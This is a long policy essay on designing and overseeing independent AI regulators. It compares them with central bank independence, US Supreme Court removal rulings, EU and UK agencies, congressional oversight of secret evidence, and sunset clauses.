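Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tested more explanations for inflation between 1973 and 1994. In eighteen rich countries, central bank independence, considered alone, was associated with lower inflation. When they added openness to trade, political instability, public debt, past inflation and other factors, its estimated effect halved and lost statistical significance. Financial-sector opposition did not explain much either, so the results offer Posen little support. But with nine explanatory variables and only eighteen countries, the test could easily miss a real effect.

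Studies are divided on whether independence lowers inflation. Parkin describes a review of 59 studies in which 202 of the 384 regressions showed that independence significantly lowered inflation. The effect also seems to depend on a few banks. In one data set from 1988 to 2000, it was no longer significant once the three most independent banks were left out. Parkin then compared advanced economies that had changed their arrangements with others that had not, and found that greater independence made inflation steadier and may have lowered it. Countries that adopted a public inflation target got lower inflation whether or not their central bank was independent, which suggests that a clear and measurable goal accounts for some of the effect usually credited to independence.

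Newer data sets are much larger. Romelli's *New data and recent trends in central bank independence* codes the laws of 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and finds 370 reforms that changed a bank's independence, 279 of which increased it. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, uses these data from 1972 onwards. It finds that reforms restrained the growth of the money supply, most of all in democracies, but that large reforms took ten years to reach their full effect. It also describes a "seesaw effect", in which a government grants independence by law and then takes control back by appointing a loyal governor. Its main measure is how much faster the money supply grows than the economy, and the link between that measure and inflation has weakened in rich countries.

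Garriga and Rodriguez (2019) found that inflation was lower where central banks were more independent in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013, which contradicts the earlier result for poor countries. But a study of 37 advanced economies, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025), found that independence had no significant effect, while the general quality of a country's institutions had a consistent one. One possible reason is that rich countries now differ less in how independent their central banks are. None of the advanced economies in the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* had a strongly independent central bank in the 1980s, but half did by 2003.

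Central bank independence probably helps to hold inflation down, at least where governments generally obey the law. The effect is smaller and less certain than the early scatter diagrams suggested, and a statute alone does not secure independence. *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) concludes that political pressure often leads central banks to change their policies, and that this pressure does not come only from populist governments.

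### Tucker's conditions

Even if independence works, a democracy may not want much of it. Voters can remove a government but not a central banker. Tucker's answer is a list of seven conditions, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*. After wide public debate, legislators may give power to an independent agency only if:

1. they can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
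3. the government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy;
4. the agency's instruments should work, and outside experts can judge them;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, about society's values or about the distribution of political power;
6. the legislature is able to oversee the agency;
7. society can give officials enough esteem to make them care about doing the job well.

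The list omits expertise because the need for expert knowledge does not by itself justify independence. An expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister. Independence is justified when ministers would understand the advice and still have reason to ignore it.

Even central banks do not always meet the test for independence. Lawrence Summers, who had helped produce the early evidence for independence, told Tucker in 2017 that the case for it had weakened, because inflation was too low rather than too high and central banks were making decisions about credit and exchange rates that democracies normally leave to politicians. Tucker replied that the commitment problem extended beyond inflation. After 2008, he argued, elected politicians could not have provided the same monetary stimulus, because savers would have objected and nobody would have trusted the politicians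 to stop.

Tucker is more critical of bank supervision, which resembles AI testing more closely than interest-rate policy does. Supervisors check whether each bank is sound, usually under a vague goal such as "safety and soundness", and they keep their findings secret. The legislature learns how good the supervision was only after a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. He wants politicians to set or approve a standard for how much stress the financial system must withstand. Money and Banking mentions one version, a limit on how often the country should expect a severe crisis.

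### Whether AI safety fits

AI safety meets the third condition best. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model above a certain level of danger, and a developer spends a billion dollars training a model that turns out to exceed the limit. By then the money is gone, customers are waiting and a foreign rival is about to release something similar. The government lets the model through because the benefits would come before the next election, while any harm might come after it. Developers can predict this, so they spend less on safety than they would if they believed the threat. An independent body with a reputation for enforcing the limit could make the threat believable. It could also keep a government that had promised light rules from banning models in a panic after an accident.

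The comparison with inflation is imperfect, though. In Barro and Gordon's model, policymakers who give in to the temptation to inflate gain nothing on average, because the public expects it. Society therefore loses nothing in normal times by having a strict central banker. But releasing an AI model early can bring real gains, such as a faster search for new drugs, even if everyone expects the release. A government that allows it may be weighing the risk differently from its critics rather than breaking a promise. An independent regulator that stopped it would be imposing its own view of how much risk those gains are worth.

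The first condition, a goal that legislators can specify, is the hardest to meet. Anyone can compare monthly inflation figures with a 2 per cent target, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. A count of reported incidents would not work, because it can rise when companies become more honest. A limit on the frequency of crises is already hard to check in finance. It would be harder to check for AI, because economists can study many past banking crises, whereas the AI accidents that worry governments most have not happened. Research on AI regulators has the same problem. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, but it measures what the policies provide on paper, not what they achieve.

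The public has settled preferences only about extreme cases. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help a terrorist make a pathogen, but governments, companies and researchers openly disagree about how long to hold back a useful model while testers rule that out. Tucker would leave such questions to elected politicians, as he would much of environmental policy, according to Five Books' *Unelected Power*.

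Decisions about AI releases can also bring large gains to some people and large losses to others. Blocking one company's model can send its customers to a rival, and a costly testing rule can shut out small developers. Delay may protect some workers' jobs while keeping a useful tool from patients. Interest rates also move money between savers and borrowers, but a central bank does not normally choose which company may sell its product. Tucker also says that an independent agency's penalties should not include ruinous fines. An order to withdraw a small developer's only model could do as much damage as such a fine.

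These difficulties count most against goal independence. A legislature could set the threshold, such as the 50 simulated cyberattacks in the earlier example, and leave an independent body to run the test and report the score. Outsiders could check the result by repeating the test, and the body would not have to decide how much risk is worth taking. It would still need protection from ministers and developers who wanted a lower score. The legislature would have to revise the threshold as models and attacks changed, and each revision would give companies another chance to lobby for a higher one.

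## Presidential and ministerial control of AI regulators

Central bankers can resist a government partly because it cannot dismiss them over a disagreement. Most American regulators have now lost that protection. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it let the Federal Reserve keep its protection. The *Slaughter* ruling would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator that wrote rules or fined companies.

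### Who should be able to dismiss a regulator

The case for presidential control is that officials who can ban a product or fine a company hold government power over citizens, so citizens need a way to remove those who use it badly. Citizens cannot vote out a commissioner, but they can vote out the president. They can fairly blame the president for a commissioner's decisions only if the president could have dismissed the commissioner. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts used Alexander Hamilton's version of this argument, which is that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others and the public cannot tell who was at fault.

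One argument against presidential control is that a president who can dismiss officials for any reason can dismiss one for clearing a critic's AI model or refusing to clear a friend's. Few dismissals may be necessary, because the remaining officials can work out what the president wants. Elections are a weak check on this power, because voters also judge a president on the economy, wars and much else, and a second-term president will not face them again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, warned that the ruling could lead to "submission, instability, and even oppression", as Fortune (2026) reported.

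### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

The rule that the Court abandoned in 2026 came from a dispute over William Humphrey, a Republican former congressman who joined the FTC in 1925. Humphrey had close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. After Democrats won the 1932 election, President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Humphrey, a firm conservative, to get a commissioner more sympathetic to the New Deal. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these. Humphrey sued but died during the case, and his executor continued the claim for back pay.

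In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously ruled for Humphrey's estate. Nine years earlier, in a case about an Oregon postmaster, it had held that presidents may remove executive officers, but it distinguished the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Both sides of the democratic argument can cite the case. The law stopped a president from removing an official over politics, but that official was sympathetic to industry and stood in the way of a policy that voters had just endorsed.

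Congress gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of other agencies. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, that other officers only help the president use it, and that they remain answerable only if the president can remove them. The Court found that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. It overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

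Much of the disagreement concerns a debate in 1789, when the first Congress created the departments of foreign affairs, war and the treasury. The House deleted a clause that made the foreign secretary "removable by the President", because it might suggest that the president needed Congress's permission. Roberts took this as proof that the president holds the removal power and that Congress cannot limit it. Sotomayor replied that the House had decided only whether the president had the power, not whether Congress could restrict it. She also pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

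The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court decided only the FTC's case, but concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. It adds that the ruling could also weaken the job protection of administrative judges and ordinary civil servants. That would matter for AI because civil servants usually run the tests.

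### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Federal law lets the president remove a governor "for cause", and the government argued that no court could review the president's view of what counts as cause. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four and left Cook in office while the lower courts decide her case. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times.

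According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court decided the case on procedural grounds, because Trump had not given Cook the notice and hearing the statute requires. The hearing can be modest, perhaps only in writing. The Court did not decide whether the alleged fraud would justify dismissal, but it set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

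The Court also upheld the protection on historical grounds, though the government had not challenged it. The majority treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to two early national banks. The first Congress created one whose directors answered only to private stockholders, and the Second Bank of the United States had similar independence. Justice Clarence Thomas would have left the question undecided or applied *Slaughter* to the Fed as well. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. The Fed also writes rules for private banks and fines them, which looks much like what the FTC does.

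The Court did not rely on the commitment problem that economists use to justify independence, so an AI regulator could not win by showing that it faces the same problem. It would need a precedent from the early republic, and AI testing has no obvious one. Congress could not avoid this requirement by giving the job to the Fed, because the Court said in *Cook* that Congress may not assign the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (Jones Day, 2026).

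### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

When Congress separated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from the promoters of nuclear power, it gave the new regulator five members with fixed terms and the same protection from dismissal as FTC commissioners. Trump began to override that independence in February 2025, more than a year before *Slaughter*, when he ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order exempted the Fed's monetary policy.

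A second order, in May 2025, dealt only with the NRC. It required the commission to rewrite its regulations, decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and reconsider its radiation standards. It also set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without stating a cause. The *Slaughter* dissent lists the NRC among the agencies whose heads the president could now remove at will, according to DLA Piper.

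Supporters can fairly argue that the NRC's reviews were slow and expensive, and that an elected president may decide the country needs more reactors. But the 2050 goal brings back part of the conflict that Congress tried to remove in 1974, since the regulator must again serve a plan to expand the industry. The NRC still has its own staff and budget and sits outside the Energy Department, but this separation did not guarantee that its direction would be independent. This is evidence of political control, but it does not show that reactors have become less safe, and any decline in safety could take decades to appear.

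### American AI proposals under the new rule

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law under which an "independent oversight body" would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and audit companies that applied for licenses. After *Slaughter*, Congress could still create this body and give it strict conflict-of-interest rules, but the president could probably dismiss its members at will. In 2025 the same senators introduced a bill that would instead assign the testing of advanced models to the Energy Department, whose secretary the president can already dismiss at will.

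Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, proposes a five-member commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). The commission would investigate companies, require reports from them, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, and it might also license models. Sunstein thinks there is a good argument for making it independent but doubts that Congress can, because the powers that would make it effective also bring it under *Slaughter*. He still argues for five members, because a group deliberates more and hears more perspectives than a single head.

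The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in the House in July 2026, has a weaker structure. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. The essay suggests that the omission was left over from an earlier draft, which gave most of the duties to a CAISI director whom the secretary would have appointed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July. It was still there in September.

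Congress might try to protect this under secretary from dismissal. The Court has allowed such protection for some "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, and it did not say in *Slaughter* whether that exception survives. But in recent cases it had limited the exception to officers with narrow duties and no policymaking authority, which would exclude an under secretary who writes the national rules for frontier AI.

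Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, according to Gadinis (2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill with the same blocking power and a duty of care for AI companies. On 14 September, Thune told Axios that guardrails for frontier models made sense, while Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Thune nevertheless thought that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to Kight (2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among legislators.

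Trump, by contrast, wrote in a post that week that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, took this as an accurate warning, because the president could fire the head of any new AI agency. He therefore prefers private standard-setters and auditors. The claim that every agency except the Fed now answers to the White House goes a little further than the Court did, but it is a reasonable prediction for any agency that can block a release.

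The president already has some power to block AI models without a new agency. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models turned a voluntary testing scheme into de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. A statute could at least define when the government may block a model, but it would also give that power to every later president.

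### What Congress can still require

Testing has the best chance of remaining independent of the president. In *Slaughter* the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. The leaders of a body that ran tests and reported the scores, but could not write rules, issue fines or block a release, might therefore keep their protection from removal. The Court has not ruled on such a body, and a power to compel companies to hand over their models could make it look more like an enforcer. The officials who acted on its findings would still work for the president.

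As a substitute for job security, Senate confirmation is useful mainly when an official is appointed. It can keep out an obvious crony, but it does not protect an official who later displeases the president. Presidents can also often fill a vacant department post without it for months by using an acting official.

The Congressional Research Service suggests rules that stop a commission from acting with too few members or without a supermajority. Suppose an AI commission had five seats, three of them held by the president's party, and needed four votes to act. The president's allies could not punish a rival company without a vote from the other party. If the president dismissed the two minority members, the remaining three could not act. This would prevent misuse but could cause paralysis, which might suit a president who opposed regulation. A paralyzed commission would keep all new models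 off the market if they needed its approval, but it could not stop any if they could go on sale unless it objected.

A duty to give reasons is probably the strongest substitute, because courts can enforce it. An agency that blocks a model must cite evidence for its decision, which is harder if the real reason was pressure from the White House. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures of this kind. The duty is weaker against favouritism, since an agency that decides not to investigate a friend's model may never have to explain itself.

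Consultation is an even weaker check. Sunstein suggests that the commission might have to consult the secretaries of defense and state and the White House budget director, who could add expertise but all work for the president. Consulting an outside scientific panel would be a better check if the panel published its advice. Sunstein also suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. No court could enforce the promise and the next president could ignore it, so it would protect commissioners only while breaking it would hurt the president politically.

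### Europe and Britain

European judges have reached almost the opposite conclusion about democracy and independence. A 1995 EU directive required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". German states put the authorities that supervised private companies under government oversight, and Germany argued that democracy required this oversight. In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that the mere risk of political influence violated the directive's requirement. A state government might, for instance, want to go easy on a company important to the local economy.

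The Court of Justice held that democracy does not require every authority to be under a minister's control. Parliament or the government can appoint an authority's leaders, legislation can define its powers, parliament can demand reports and courts can review its decisions. In 2014 the Court also ruled against Hungary, which had cut short its data protection commissioner's term by reorganising the office. The US Congress, by contrast, can reorganise or abolish an agency whose decisions it dislikes.

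The EU's AI Office lacks this kind of independence because it is part of the European Commission, and its staff work under the commissioners. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so national ministers cannot simply order the AI Office to spare a company from their own country. The European Parliament can also remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, and if it chose to delay a fine on an American developer during a trade dispute, the AI Office would have no separate legal status that would let it resist.

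The EU could create a separate AI agency, but EU case law limits what the agency could decide. In *Meroni* (1958), the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had delegated powers to private-law bodies managing a scrap metal scheme, and the Court of Justice annulled decisions based on those powers. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not broad discretion over policy, because that would shift responsibility to a body the treaty had not made responsible. The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions. An EU AI agency could therefore probably run tests and restrict models that crossed a set threshold, but not decide how much risk Europeans should accept.

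The UK's AI Security Institute has less legal protection than either of these arrangements. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was not established by statute. Ministers can change its priorities, cut its budget or close it without new legislation, although they have to answer to Parliament for doing so. The institute cannot block an AI model, so the main danger is that ministers could influence what it tests and publishes.

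A British statute would help but would not remove ministers' influence. The Competition and Markets Authority has statutory powers and makes its own decisions on individual mergers, but in January 2025 its chair left after ministers decided it needed to do more for economic growth. They chose a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair.

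## Legislative oversight, secret evidence and laws that expire

Congress can no longer protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal, but it still decides whether the regulator exists, what powers and money it has, and what it must report. These controls work only if legislators can find out what the regulator is doing, which is hard when the evidence is secret.

### How a legislature controls a body it created

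A statute is the most durable control, because the executive cannot change it alone. CAISI has no statute of its own, so the executive was able to create it in 2023 and later rename it without a vote in Congress. A bipartisan bill would authorize the centre by law, according to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Hickenlooper's office.

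Congress has more trouble taking a power back than granting it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which had let a single chamber cancel an executive decision. To cancel one now, Congress has to pass a new law, which the president can veto. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), but it usually takes 60 votes to pass a bill there and 67 to override a veto.

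Congress can also cut an agency's budget or forbid it to spend money on a particular activity. Forcing an agency to spend is harder. In 2025 the Trump administration withheld about $4 billion of foreign aid that Congress had approved, and the Supreme Court let it do so while the lawsuit continued.

Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or hand over documents. The majority party usually controls subpoenas, so Democrats will gain that power in both chambers on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries Democrats have announced, including one into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. An administration can resist a subpoena for most of a two-year Congress. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but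 he did not testify until June 2021.

Legislators rarely have time to go through an agency's files, so they rely on auditors. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Inspectors general work inside departments, investigate waste and misconduct, and report to both the department's head and Congress. They have easier access to the files than the Government Accountability Office does, but they are also easier to remove than its head. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

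### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of supervising an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to inspect decisions and complain, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, and that many scholars had mistaken this preference for neglect of oversight. Patrols use up legislators' time on decisions that harm no voter, whereas with alarms the people complaining spend most of the time and money, and legislators get credit for helping them.

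A legislature that relies on complaints to oversee an AI regulator will miss failures that outsiders cannot see. Attacks and accidents are often visible. After a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate its role, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But no outsider would notice that government testers had given a model too few attempts at a task, or that an official had softened a finding about an unreleased model. The legislature would also hear far more about excessive strictness than about laxity, because a developer knows at once that an agency has wrongly blocked its model and can afford lobbyists to complain, while the people a wrongly approved model might hurt do not yet know they are at risk.

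Patrols can correct some of this. Suppose an agency reviews 40 models a year and botches two of the reviews. If auditors re-examine eight at random, the chance that they pick at least one bad review is 1 − (32 × 31)/(40 × 39), or about 36 per cent. Over three such years it is about 74 per cent. The auditors still have to recognise the mistake, which may mean running the tests again. They could concentrate on the most capable models, but then the agency would know that nobody would check its other reviews.

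AI therefore needs more patrolling than most regulated industries, plus alarms that employees of the developers and the agency can raise.

### When the evidence is secret

Developers treat many test results as trade secrets, and governments classify results that could help someone carry out an attack. Suppose an agency tells Congress that a model is too dangerous to release and that the proof is classified. Congress would find it hard to tell whether the agency is right or is punishing a company that the president dislikes. A claim that secret tests found nothing wrong would be just as hard to check. In August 2026 Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other senators pressed the administration about its standards for judging a model's national security risk. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's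 office, called those standards opaque.

One remedy is a committee with access to secrets. The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House in 1977, after investigations had exposed illegal spying on Americans and plots to kill foreign leaders. The committees' record is mixed. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, the intelligence agencies produced a 92-page classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. All senators could read it in a secure room, but *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six had read past the five-page summary. In 2004 the Senate committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments went further than the evidence. Legislators might face a similar secret claim about the danger of an AI model.

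The committees have done better at reconstructing failures. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began using brutal interrogation methods in 2002 and until 2006 briefed only the leaders of the Senate committee about them. The committee's staff later reviewed more than six million pages of records. Their summary, published in 2014, years after the programme ended, found that the CIA had given Congress inaccurate information about how well the methods worked.

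Access to secrets also restricts what members can tell voters. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not reveal why, and the public found out in June from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The political scientist Amy Zegart blames Congress itself for much of the committees' weakness. She argues that intelligence work wins members few votes, House limits on committee service remove them once they have learned the subject, and other committees control most of the money.

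A legislator who can read a secret test report may still not know whether the test was any good. A technical office would help with that. Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In 1988 the office studied the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence and judged that there was a significant chance of catastrophic failure the first time the system had to work in a real war. The Pentagon's secrecy review kept part of the study out of the public version, but Congress had a judgment from experts who did not work for the Pentagon. A new office could do the same for AI if the law gave it access to the models.

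Classified annexes require fewer resources. A regulator publishes its conclusion and general method, and keeps details that would help an attacker in a secret supplement for cleared readers. The committee has a fixed record to compare with what happens later. But the regulator decides what the public sees. The public version of the Iraq estimate left out many of the doubts in the classified one. A law could require the public part to mention any disagreement among the testers.

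Whistleblowers can report what official documents leave out, if nobody blocks the report. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint credible and urgent, which meant the law required the acting intelligence director to send it to Congress within seven days. The director withheld it, and Congress learned of it because the inspector general told the committees it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

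Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws should keep working when the executive neglects or abuses them. Engineers speak of "graceful degradation" when a system keeps working after a part breaks, as when an aircraft lands with a dead engine. The essay's main example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill covering workers who report what they reasonably believe is an AI danger, even if their employer has broken no law. If the Labor Department has not decided a retaliation case within 180 days, the worker can take it to a federal court. A hostile department could still hastily reject the case before the deadline, but it would have to take a position on the record.

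The Asterisk essay also proposes reviving the technology office and funding technical help for state attorneys general through the FTC, though the FTC is a weaker choice for this after *Slaughter*. It acknowledges that spreading authority can also slow an administration with good policies. Of these remedies, the technology office would probably fill the largest gap, because Congress already has committees that can see secret evidence but has few people of its own who could repeat an AI test.

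### A select committee or a commission

Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Democratic senators began debating how to set limits on AI quickly after their party's victory in the November 2026 midterm elections. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and suggested a Select Committee on AI, which the Senate would set up for this subject alone. He wrote that the committee could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" but did not specify whether it could write bills.

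Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego's version is the most specific. It would have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

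The chairs of existing committees have reasons to object to a new committee, which would compete with theirs for staff, witnesses and attention. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), the Commerce Committee already oversees the FTC and NIST, CAISI's parent body. The Banking Committee handles export controls. Adding committees can also burden agencies. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

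Van Hollen's rival plan partly meets this objection. It would strengthen the existing committees' oversight of AI, create a bipartisan joint committee and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer had been preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs for months. Under either plan, a committee with no power over bills or budgets would have the weakness that Zegart found in the intelligence committees.

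Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, wants a temporary body that includes outsiders. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, public-interest and industry representatives and independent experts. It would have six months to produce a first report on four questions:

- what the federal government's role should be and which abilities it lacks;
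- what developers and users of AI must do, and how the government should enforce it;
- how companies, agencies and allies should share information;
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China.

Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies immediately, before the report is finished. The proposal for a commission rests on two precedents. After the Cold War, a congressional commission recommended turning the intelligence agencies toward new threats such as terrorism. After the September 11 attacks, a task force at the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, took six months to draft a plan for sharing intelligence, and much of the plan later became law. But the first commission's advice, issued in 1996, did not prevent the attacks five years later. A commission can give Congress a plan quickly, but once it has disbanded it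 cannot check whether anyone follows the plan. News From The States describes a bipartisan Senate bill, sponsored by Ted Cruz and others, that would create an advisory commission on the narrower subject of AI ethics.

### Sunset clauses and review clauses

Under a sunset clause, a power or body ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Proposals for a temporary freeze on state AI laws also use a sunset clause. A review clause, such as Article 112 of the EU AI Act, only requires someone to study the law and report on it. Under Article 112, the European Commission must evaluate the AI Office by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be evaluating its own staff. The Act stays in force even if the evaluation is damning or never appears.

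An expiry date can make an abused power easier to end. Suppose Congress permanently lets an agency delay AI releases, the agency abuses the power, and the president wants to keep it. Repeal would require two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so 34 senators could save the power. If the power expires instead, its supporters usually need 60 votes in the Senate to renew it, so 41 senators can end it. An expiry date also suits a subject that legislators do not yet understand well, and it may persuade doubters to accept a strong power for a trial period.

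The objection is that those 41 senators can end a power that works well, or threaten to end it unless they get something unrelated. AI companies could also time their lobbying to the expiry date, and might put off spending on compliance in the hope that the law lapses.

### What happened at the deadlines

Congress created the independent counsel in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, so that someone outside the Justice Department's control could investigate senior officials. The law came up for renewal every five years. Republicans were angry about the long inquiry into the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and the law lapsed in 1992. Congress revived it in 1994. By 1999 Democrats had been through Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton, and Starr himself testified against renewal. The law lapsed for good that June, although open investigations could continue.

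This is a good case for sunsets, because both parties had learned from experience and neither had to organise a repeal. But even with these deadlines, Congress renewed the law three times without fixing its main faults, chiefly that a counsel had almost unlimited time and money to pursue one person. Its replacement was a weaker system of special counsels under Justice Department rules, which the department can change.

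Surveillance law has had more deadlines. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies also pick up messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search them. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's approval rules for such searches into law. The FBI's count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The deadline explains only part of the drop, because the FBI had begun tightening its rules earlier. The count may also be unreliable. California Insider quoted Representative Jamie Raskin as saying the FBI "has no idea" how many searches it ran last year.

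Congress renewed section 702 for just two years in 2024, then extended it by 45 days in April 2026. In return for the extension, senators secured a deal to declassify a secret court opinion within 15 days, according to Defense One's *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (2026). But the senators had little left to bargain with after they voted. More than seven weeks later, the court's order still did not appear to be public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

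The next extension failed largely over other matters. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with little intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to support an extension while Pulte was in line for the job. Trump linked an extension to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, for the first time in its history, even though the government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

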